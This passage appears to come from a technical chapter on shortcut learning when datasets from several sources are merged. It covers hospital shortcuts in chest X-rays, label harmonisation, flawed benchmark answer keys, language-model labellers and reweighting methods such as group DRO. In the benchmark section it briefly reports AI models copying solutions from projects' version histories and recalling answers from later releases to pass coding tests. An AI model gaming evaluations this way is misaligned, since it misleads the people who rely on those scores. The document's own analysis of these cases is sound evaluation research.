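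With simple word-presence features, the adjusted model's area under the precision-recall curve stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 as the prevalences changed, while the unadjusted model's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted model scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when most positives came from MIMIC, which reversed the training correlation. It scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower when the test data strengthened that correlation, because the shortcut then helped the unadjusted model.

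### Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays

These text experiments used artificial prevalences, whereas Compton and colleagues used those they found in four public chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained models to predict nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, a label for having any of them, and a label for no finding. Prevalence differed greatly between datasets. Pneumothorax, for example, appeared in 9.25 per cent of CheXpert's images and 0.31 per cent of PadChest's.

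For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, Compton and colleagues trained one network on the first hospital's data and another on data from both. They tested both networks on held-out images from the two hospitals, divided into positives and negatives from each to make four groups. Adding the second hospital reduced worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43 per cent). This is surprising because the added images came from one of the two test hospitals, which made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers cut the merged dataset to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51 per cent, so some of the benefit of merging came from having more images.

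To see whether the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers compared changes in accuracy for positive and negative images from each hospital. Pneumonia had a prevalence of 6.82 per cent in MIMIC and 1.31 per cent in NIH, so the shortcut is to call MIMIC images positive and NIH images negative. It is right for MIMIC's positives and NIH's negatives, and wrong for MIMIC's negatives and NIH's positives. Learning more about lungs should not make a network less accurate on any of these groups. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose where the shortcut was right and fell where it was wrong.

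A linear classifier trained on the networks' last-layer activations could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals the network had never seen, but it identified the disease only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. A network trained to recognise the source could use an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image to distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

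Text models also retain traces of the datasets they learned from. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on several merged datasets with models trained with one of those datasets left out. They could identify the missing dataset every time from the difference in how strongly the two models associated particular words with particular labels.

Merging datasets improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in almost every case, but often reduced it for pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied a lot between hospitals. Pneumonia was harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 compared with 0.36 for cardiomegaly. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on the hospital when the disease itself is hard to see, as in the two-source example. They also mention that the datasets may have used different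 criteria for their labels.

For most diseases, the damage was greater when the added dataset had a lower prevalence than the original. Worst-group accuracies as low as 0.16 suggest the networks missed most positives in at least one hospital. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the pattern in the 37 declines, because adding mostly negative images makes positives rarer, and a network will then label fewer images positive at a fixed threshold even if it ignores the hospital. However, that would reduce accuracy on positives from both hospitals and raise it on negatives from both, which doesn't match the shortcut pattern.

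### Why balancing does not always help

If unequal prevalences create the correlation, equalising them is an obvious remedy. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding negative images from the hospital with the lower prevalence, which is one of several ways to balance a dataset. Of the 47 cases where merging had hurt performance, the balanced merger did better than the unbalanced one in 45, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33. The table gives the share of comparisons, out of 27 for each added dataset, in which training on two hospitals did worse than training on one.

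| Added dataset | Worse than one hospital, unbalanced | Worse than one hospital, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |

Balancing also discards data, which can make results worse. It did so in 26 of the 61 cases where merging had not hurt. When Compton and colleagues kept dataset size fixed, the share of all comparisons in which balancing reduced worst-group accuracy fell from 27 to 16 per cent. Balancing helped most when the prevalences were very different. Some of that benefit may be unrelated to the shortcut, since discarding negatives raises the overall share of positives, which tends to make a network miss fewer of them.

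Compton and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why balancing can fail, taken from work by Puli and co-authors. Balancing makes the label independent of the hospital over the whole dataset, but the two can still be dependent among images that look alike. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, so the data are balanced. A streak appears on a scan if the patient is ill, and also on every scan from hospital B because of its scanner. Among scans with a streak, two thirds come from ill patients. But at hospital A all patients with a streak are ill, while at hospital B only half are. If nothing in the scan identifies the hospital, a model has to give both groups the same probability of illness, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the scan also showed the hospital's name, the model could give the right probability for each.

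Balancing should therefore work less well when the input only partly reveals the source. Compton and colleagues found some support for this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the activations of networks trained on that label revealed the least about the hospital. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single disease and even those activations identified the hospital 93 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for other labels.

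Balancing still did well in Tan and colleagues' later experiments with text. Discarding examples until source and label were uncorrelated raised the average worst-group accuracy on the reversed test sets from 0.57 to 0.65, the best average among the 18 training methods they compared. The average error rate in the worst group was still 35%.

### When another source helps

The choice of source matters as well as its prevalence. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe merging as a trade-off between the size of the training data and their similarity to the target. If a divergence δ measures how far a dataset is from the target and averages linearly, then merging n₁ examples from one source with n₂ from another gives

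δ(merged) = [n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)] δ₁ + [n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] δ₂.

A large second source that is unlike the target can therefore move the merged data far from the target. Real divergences do not average this exactly, and Shen and colleagues use the formula only to illustrate the problem.

They tested the trade-off by predicting whether patients would die, using records from 12 American intensive care units with 1,500 training patients from each. This time they tested each model only on the original hospital. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01. To predict which hospitals would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much as Torralba and Efros did with photographs, and used its average score to measure the distance between them. AUC tended to drop more between training at one hospital and testing at another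 when the distance was greater. The correlation was only −0.30, but differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with the drop.

For one hospital, a logistic regression trained only on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same amount of data from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842. At another hospital, an LSTM, a more flexible model and a type of neural network, improved slightly even with data from the three furthest hospitals. It is therefore hard to predict how different a source must be to do harm. Although data from the three closest hospitals improved the AUC at the first hospital, it reduced accuracy for the worst-performing subgroup there from 0.750 to 0.500, but the subgroups were small.

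The simplest source shortcut, adding a fixed amount to each patient's score depending on the hospital, cannot explain these changes in AUC. Patients at the same hospital all get the same addition, so their ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. When merging lowers the AUC on one source, the model must have learned something else that does not apply there, or learned the task less well.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a decline of this kind. The experiments started with mammograms from a screening programme, where most women are healthy, and added datasets with a high share of abnormal scans. Performance on the screening programme's test images fell with each dataset added. A network could tell three of the datasets apart almost perfectly, and the paper gives this as the explanation for the decline. Being able to recognise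 the dataset would not by itself lower the AUC within the screening data, but it is plausible that training rewarded the network for doing so, and that it therefore learned less about how cancer looks within a single dataset.

Research on tissue slides supports the idea that a stronger correlation between source and label reduces accuracy more. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) increased the correlation between medical centre and label in the training data for several pathology foundation models (networks pretrained on large collections of slides) and found that accuracy fell steadily across models and datasets. The size of the drop also depended on how the classifier combined the parts of a slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) had already found that such models often confuse a tissue image with images of a different cancer type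 from the same centre.

### Sources that carry a single label

In the extreme case, all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. The source then predicts the label perfectly, so a model that relies on it can classify every training example correctly. Dropping or repeating examples cannot balance the labels within each source, because each source has only one label.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) describes a deliberate test of this case. All the malignant scans came from the Duke dataset and all the negative ones from fastMRI. The researchers trained two networks on the merged data, then tested them on a third dataset, MAMA-MIA, in which the source did not indicate the label. Accuracy was 50 per cent for one network and 53 per cent for the other. Both detected more than 99 per cent of the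 tumours, but only because they labelled almost every scan malignant, so recall alone would have made them look excellent. Presumably the new scans looked more like Duke's than like fastMRI's, in ways that had nothing to do with cancer.

People also create such datasets by accident. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public benchmark of brain scans in which all the images without tumours come from one source and those with tumours come from others. A classifier given only the files' metadata scored 0.959 at telling the two groups apart. An image network doesn't receive the metadata, but the pixels can carry similar information, such as traces of resizing. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a network can detect tumours.

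The same metadata test on a collection of chest X-rays scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training data, but 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official test set.

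## Relabelling data so that labels mean the same across sources

Even a perfectly balanced merged dataset has contradictory labels if its sources define them differently. Two datasets may use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing. The best-documented cases come from semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as "road" or "sky". Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* that pickups count as trucks in the VIPER dataset, cars in Vistas and vans in ADE20K. The class named "train" in the COCO dataset is named "on rails" in Vistas.

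A model trained on VIPER, Vistas and ADE20K together sees similar pickups with three different labels, which is concept shift between sources. The model can label every pickup correctly by first identifying which dataset the image comes from. If it can't identify the dataset, it can do no better than pick the most common of the three labels. Contradictory labels therefore encourage a model to learn to identify the source, even when each class is equally common in every dataset.

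### Rules for a common set of classes

Bevandić and colleagues treat a class as the set of everything it covers. They compare classes from different datasets in pairs and apply three rules until no two classes overlap:

- Merge: if c₁ = c₂, replace both with one class. "Sky" means the same in Cityscapes and WildDash, two datasets of driving scenes.
- Split: if c₁ contains all of c₂ and more, keep c₂ and make a new class of the remainder, c₁ \ c₂. "Car" in the KITTI dataset includes vans, so it becomes "car" and "van".
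- Overlap: if c₁ and c₂ share some members but each also has others, replace them with three classes, c₁ ∩ c₂, c₁ \ c₂ and c₂ \ c₁. "Truck" covers trucks and pickups in VIPER but trucks and trailers in ADE20K, which gives "truck", "pickup" and "trailer".

The same rules work for safety labels. Suppose dataset A calls a message "harmful" if it asks for dangerous instructions or threatens someone, and dataset B calls a message "toxic" if it threatens or insults someone. If each message does at most one of these things, the common set has four classes:

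| Common class | Label in A | Label in B |
|---|---|---|
| Request for dangerous instructions | harmful | not toxic |
| Threat | harmful | toxic |
| Insult | not harmful | toxic |
| None of these | not harmful | not toxic |

Treating "harmful" and "toxic" as the same positive label would give contradictory labels to insults, which are toxic but not harmful, and to harmful requests that are not toxic. Merging overlapping labels into broader classes would not solve this, because every example would end up in a single class. "Harmful" and "toxic" both include threats, "toxic" and "not harmful" both include insults, and "not harmful" and "not toxic" both include innocent messages.

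One solution is for annotators to reread the messages and sort them into the four classes. Bevandić and colleagues avoid this by treating each original label as partial information. Their model gives a probability p_u to every common class u, and the loss for an original label c is

−ln Σ p_u, summed over the common classes u that c covers.

If the model gives a message probabilities of 0.1 for a request, 0.6 for a threat, 0.2 for an insult and 0.1 for none of these, then "harmful" (a request or threat) has a probability of 0.7 and "toxic" (a threat or insult) has a probability of 0.8. If the message comes from A with the label "harmful", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Neither dataset labels threats separately, but a threat is the only class that fits both "harmful" in A and "toxic" in B, so a model trained on threats from both could learn to recognise them.

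Bevandić and colleagues tested this with Cityscapes. They combined cars, buses and trucks into one class in half of the training images, and cars, bicycles and motorcycles in the other half, so no image had a label for cars alone. They scored the model by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The model scored 93.6 per cent on cars, compared with 94.4 per cent for a model trained on the original labels. It scored between 1 and 16 points lower than that model on the other four kinds of vehicle.

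Both halves came from one dataset and had similar content, which made the test easier than merging two separate datasets. A model that can recognise which source an example came from could label threats as "requests" in A and "insults" in B without increasing its loss.

### MSeg's controlled comparison

*MSeg* (Lambert, Liu et al., 2021) combined seven segmentation datasets of everyday, driving and indoor scenes. Merging classes with synonymous names left 316 classes, and further merging and splitting reduced these to 194. Merging requires no relabelling but loses detail. Splitting a class keeps the detail, but someone has to relabel every object in it.

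Lambert and colleagues therefore split a class only if workers could sort its objects without redrawing their outlines. For example, workers could sort chairs into swivel chairs and others, but they could not sort "vegetation" in Cityscapes into trees and flowers, because one outline might contain both. In that case, the narrower classes were merged into "vegetation". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk relabelled 221,323 objects from 31 classes, which took more than 1.34 years of combined effort. Five workers labelled each batch, and at least a tenth of its items had known answers. Lambert and colleagues sent a batch back until every worker got all of those items right, and then took a majority vote.

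They trained the same network on three versions of the merged data and tested it on six datasets not used in training. The scores are percentages for intersection over union, averaged over classes, and the last row gives the harmonic mean.

| Test dataset | Naive merge | Common classes | Common classes and relabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday) | 17.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Context (everyday) | 19.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
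| CamVid (driving) | 56.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| WildDash (driving) | 55.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| KITTI (driving) | 61.6 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| ScanNet (indoor) | 45.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 33.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

The common set of classes accounts for 24.5 of the 26.1 points gained, and the relabelling for the other 1.6. Relabelling helped most on ScanNet, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the corrected labels for kitchen counters. On the other datasets, the differences are small enough that retraining might change them.

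But the 24.5 points exaggerate how much better the network became at recognising things. The naive network got credit for a class in a test dataset only if one of its own classes had the same name, so it could recognise an object and still score nothing. This probably explains much of its 17.8 per cent on VOC, where a network trained on COCO alone scored 73.4. The harmonic mean also gives low scores extra weight; the ordinary averages are 42.8, 61.1 and 62.3.

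Bevandić and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the naive network's classes to those of each test dataset by meaning. They trained on Vistas and WildDash and tested on five other driving datasets. The common set of classes improved the score by 1.0 to 2.9 points on four of them and lowered it by 0.6 on the fifth. The labels of two driving datasets conflict less than those of MSeg's seven datasets, so the benefit for MSeg may well be larger.

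Training on partial labels makes relabelling look even less necessary. Bevandić and colleagues did this on MSeg's seven datasets, keeping the original labels and using 294 common classes. They compared their network with one trained on the relabelled data. Even when scored only on the 194 classes in MSeg, their network did better on four datasets, worse on two and the same on one. But the test images came from the training sources, so the result doesn't show how well either network would do on a new source.

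### Finding related classes automatically

Working out by hand how several hundred classes relate is slow, and their names can be misleading. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022), who applied the three rules to six datasets, give the example of a banner on a building, which is labelled "building" in Cityscapes but "banner" in Vistas. Car windows are a harder case. Vistas labels them as part of the car, whereas VIPER labels them as whatever is visible through them. Bevandić and colleagues ignored this difference because resolving it would have roughly doubled the number of classes.

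Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation*, use a model's predictions to infer how classes in different datasets relate. For each class in one dataset, they find the class from another that the model most often predicts for the same pixels. If "road" in ADE20K and "road" in Vistas map to each other, they link the two. If zebra crossings in Vistas map to "road" in ADE20K but "road" does not map back to crossings, they treat crossings as a kind of road. When the predictions imply relations that can't all be true, they try the alternatives and keep the one that scores best on the training data.

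On MSeg's seven datasets, this produced 243 classes, compared with 294 by hand. A network trained with the automatic classes scored 0.1 to 1.1 points higher on five datasets, 0.3 lower on ADE20K and 3.3 lower on Vistas. Some matches were plainly wrong. One class combined caravans, washing machines and toasters, and another combined poles, baseball bats and skis. Mistakes about rare objects hardly affect an average over many classes, but in safety data the rarest labels may be the most serious. On text, the method might equate threats with news reports that quote them.

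### Wrong answer keys in test sets

A labelling error in the training data may or may not affect what a model learns. An error in a test set's answer key directly affects the scores. Let a be the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the share of correct solutions that the key rejects, and w the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. Then

score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

With r = 0.2 and w = 0, a model that solves 90 per cent of the tasks scores 72, and one that solves 80 per cent scores 64. The ranking is still correct if r and w are the same for both models, but they often differ between models.

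SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts checked each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

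OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 59.4 per cent of the tasks to be seriously flawed:

- In 35.5 per cent, the hidden tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report.
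- In 18.8 per cent, they checked for something the task had not asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The tests for the other 362 tasks can't reject every correct solution, because o3 passed them consistently. They could accept bad solutions, but this audit did not check for that. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers may reject working code for other reasons, so not all of the rejected solutions failed to fix the bug.

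The flaws also affect some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A model not trained on the release notes would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was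 broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, and models may have guessed or remembered what other broken tasks required. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

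Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer can contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians found errors in about one problem in 20 when they gave a random sample a second review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a human review to follow. The corrected version, released in June, fixes 135 problems and removes 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

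The set had grown since 2024, so the two error rates do not cover exactly the same problems. Still, the most likely reason for the gap is that the first reviewers missed many errors, which is unsurprising for problems this hard. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

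An error in a question can take more work to correct than an error in its grading. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed two of the hardest problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' old answers. The other had a mistake in the question, so the models had to answer a corrected version. Epoch AI reran it only on models that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4, so weaker models had no chance to gain the point.

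### Labels from language models

A language model can relabel several datasets under one set of definitions for far less than 1.34 years of human effort. To estimate its error rate, people label a random sample of the same examples and compare. The formula for test scores applies here too. If p is the true share of harmful messages, r the share of harmful messages that the labeller misses and w the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then it flags a share q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w. Solving for p gives

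p = (q − w) / (1 − r − w).

Suppose the labeller flags 12 per cent of messages, and the human-labelled sample shows that it misses 20 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The true share of harmful messages is then (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3 per cent, and 38 per cent of the messages the labeller flags are harmless. It agrees with the humans on 93.6 per cent of messages, but a labeller that never flagged anything would agree with them on 90.7 per cent.

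The sample also has to be large. Among 500 random messages, about 47 would be harmful, so if the measured miss rate were 20 per cent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent. The sample must also include messages that the labeller did not flag. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers confirmed 249 of the filter's 286 flags, or 87 per cent, but nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same way. The filter's miss rate is therefore unknown, and the benchmark may have more broken tasks than OpenAI counted.

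Human labels are only a rough standard. The engineers' views of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' on 74 per cent of the tasks the agents had flagged. The engineers named tests that were too weak as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. One can't tell how much of this disagreement was the agents' error without knowing how often two engineers agreed with each other.

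Error rates can also differ between sources, which can create a correlation between source and label that makes merging risky. Suppose 9.3 per cent of messages are harmful in each of two sources, but the second is a gaming forum full of violent slang. The labeller wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages in the first source and 15 per cent in the second, so it flags 12 per cent of all messages in the first and 21 per cent in the second. A classifier trained on these labels can then lower its loss by recognising which messages come from the gaming forum. Detecting this problem requires estimating r and w separately for each source.

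A systematic error by the labelling model is harder to notice when it affects every source equally. If the model flags any message that mentions a weapon, a classifier trained on its labels can learn to detect mentions of weapons instead of harm. Leave-one-source-out testing will not expose this shortcut if the same model labelled the held-out source, because the classifier's answers will match those labels too. A second language model may make the same error, especially if its training data were similar, so the safest check is to have people label some of the held-out messages without seeing the existing labels.

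## Resampling and reweighting training data

Even with consistent labels, source and label are correlated in a merged dataset if prevalence differs between sources. Changing how much each example counts in training can remove this correlation. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Resampling changes how often each example is used, by repeating examples from rare groups or discarding some from common ones.

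### Importance weights

Suppose a developer has examples from a training distribution P but wants a low loss on a target distribution Q. The expected loss on Q equals a weighted average over P:

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ P(x, y) [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] ℓ(f(x), y)

= E_P[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)]

The sums run over all possible pairs of input and label. The ratio w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y) is the importance weight, or how many times more common an example is in the target than in the training data. With n training examples, the estimate of the loss on the target is

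(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For any fixed model, this estimate is correct on average and approaches R_Q(f) as n grows. Choosing weights also amounts to choosing a target distribution, because minimising a loss with any weights w is the same as minimising the expected loss on a distribution proportional to w times P (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*).

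The derivation requires overlap: P(x, y) must be above zero wherever Q(x, y) is. If every positive example comes from one source, a model cannot learn from reweighting what positives from the other source look like. For the same reason, reweighting cannot prepare a model for inputs unlike any in its training data.

The developer must also know the weights or be able to estimate them. Under label shift, the weights depend only on the label, so the developer only needs to know the prevalence in the target. If pneumonia goes from 0.1 to 5 per cent of patients, each positive example gets a weight of 50 and each negative one a weight of 0.95. Under covariate shift, w = Q(x)/P(x), which the developer can estimate by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability s of coming from the target, the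 input's weight is s/(1 − s), so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. This method needs inputs from the target, which makes it domain adaptation. It also fails when the classifier is nearly perfect, as it was for some pairs of hospitals, because almost all training examples then get weights close to zero.

### Weights for the two-source example

In domain generalisation nobody knows Q. A common choice is a target in which source and label are independent. The weight for an example with label y from source z is then

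w = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z).

In the example of two sources with 1,000 items each, source A was 80 per cent positive and source B 20 per cent. Each source and each label makes up half of the merged data, so the numerator is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two common groups, A's positives and B's negatives, each make up 40 per cent of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The two rare groups each make up 10 per cent and get a weight of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

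Without weights, a rule based only on the source has an error rate of 20 per cent, which is lower than the genuine sign's 25 per cent. With weights, the rule's 400 errors count for 1,000 out of a total of 2,000, so its error rate rises to 50 per cent. The sign's error rate stays at 25 per cent because it is equally reliable in every group, so training now favours the sign.

Weighting makes the estimate of the loss noisier, because it depends heavily on the 400 rare items. The effective sample size measures this:

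n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

= 2,000² / (1,600 × 0.625² + 400 × 2.5²) = 1,280

If losses have the same variance within every group, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over 1,280 examples. The developer could also subsample, keeping only 200 examples from each of the four groups, which leaves 800.

The effective sample size and the number of items kept by subsampling both fall quickly as the correlation gets stronger. If A were 99 per cent positive and B 1 per cent, they would be 79 and 40. Only 20 of the 2,000 items would contradict the shortcut, and reweighting can't add more.

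### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights for all groups can be a poor choice if some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. The version by Sagawa and colleagues assumes that the target is some unknown mixture of the training groups and prepares for the worst one. A mixture's loss is an average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The objective is therefore to minimise

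max_g E[ℓ(f(x), y) ∣ group g].

The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time, and works as follows:

1. Give each of the m groups a weight q_g of 1/m.
2. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to q_g. Then return to step 2.

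Suppose the model in the two-source example relies on the source, so its loss is 0.2 in the common groups and 1.6 in the rare ones. With η = 0.1, ten updates per group at these losses lower the weight of each common group from 0.25 to 0.10 and raise the weight of each rare group from 0.25 to 0.40. If the losses were equal, the weights would stay equal and the method would be the same as plain balancing. The method adds less than 5 per cent to the training time.

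Fixed weights can replace the algorithm when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, so that every local minimum is a global minimum, but finding suitable weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which one model has a loss of 0.6 on its worse example. With any fixed weights, training instead selects a model that fits one example better but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

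### Just Train Twice

Labelling the groups in a large training set can be expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method, often abbreviated to JTT, that does without these labels in training. It relies on a first model to find the examples that contradict the shortcut:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but only for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
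3. Train a second model on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.
4. Choose λ and the length of the first stage using a smaller validation set that does have group labels.

If the first model in the two-source example learned only the source, E would contain exactly the 400 rare items. Setting λ to 4 would then reproduce the balanced weights, since 2.5 is four times 0.625. If the first model trained long enough to fit every example, E would be empty. The method also can't distinguish an item that contradicts the shortcut from one with the wrong label. If the first model misclassifies 50 mislabelled items, the second trains on those wrong labels with four times the usual weight.

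*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) also avoids group labels, but it reduces the weight of training examples that contain biased words. A word counts as biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80 per cent of them have the same label. The reduction is larger for words that are more frequent or more strongly tied to one label. In a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same, about 41 per cent of the training examples contained a biased word. The word for "handy", for instance, occurred in 35 examples, 33 of which had the same label.

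Du and colleagues report better results on adversarial test data and good results on ordinary data. But their threshold must flag many harmless words. If two labels are equally common, a harmless word that occurs three times has a one in four chance of having the same label each time.

### Why weights may not affect a large network

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond. In MNLI, the shortcut is negation words. Networks trained with the usual settings correctly classified at least 99 per cent of training examples even in the worst group.

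On CelebA's test images, however, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with both ordinary training and group DRO. On MNLI it was 65.7 per cent with ordinary training and 66.4 per cent with group DRO. Group DRO clearly helped only on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 76.9 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent with ordinary training.

Once a network fits every training example, every loss is close to zero and stays there when multiplied by 2.5. The largest group loss is also close to zero, so group DRO has little left to minimise. The network may have fitted the rare examples by memorising them, which doesn't improve its predictions on new examples from the same groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reproduce this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* with a linear model that receives one genuine feature, one shortcut and 1,200 columns of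 random noise. Under ordinary training, the model uses the shortcut for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

For a linear model one can be more precise. Let the margin m be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. When m is large, the logarithmic loss is about e^(−m), and a weight changes it to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Making an example's weight four times larger has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 4, or 1.39. If a linear model can separate the classes and nothing limits the size of its parameters, the margins keep growing during training, so a fixed difference of 1.39 matters less over time. The model approaches the classifier with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights. Discarding examples can still change the outcome, because the widest gap depends on which examples are present. Idrissi and colleagues point out that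 the proof covers only linear problems, but they saw a similar pattern in deep networks.

Weighting works only if something stops the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters, or stopped training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy under group DRO reached 86.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 88.3 on CelebA and 77.7 on MNLI. Early stopping made ordinary training worse on two of the datasets, where worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7 and 25.0 per cent, because a network that minimises average loss and can't fit every example will fit the common groups better than the rare ones.

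Small groups are also easier to overfit. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, to give small groups more weight in training. Combined with the parameter penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

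### Plain balancing compared with other methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO and Just Train Twice with four simple ways of balancing data. They balanced either the groups or only the labels, and did so either by drawing examples so that every batch was balanced on average or by cutting every group or label to the size of the smallest before training. They added CivilComments to the three datasets above. It contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the extra attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic or religious identity. They tried 50 settings for each method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

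| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Balanced draws, labels | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling, labels | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Balanced draws, groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
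| Subsampling, groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
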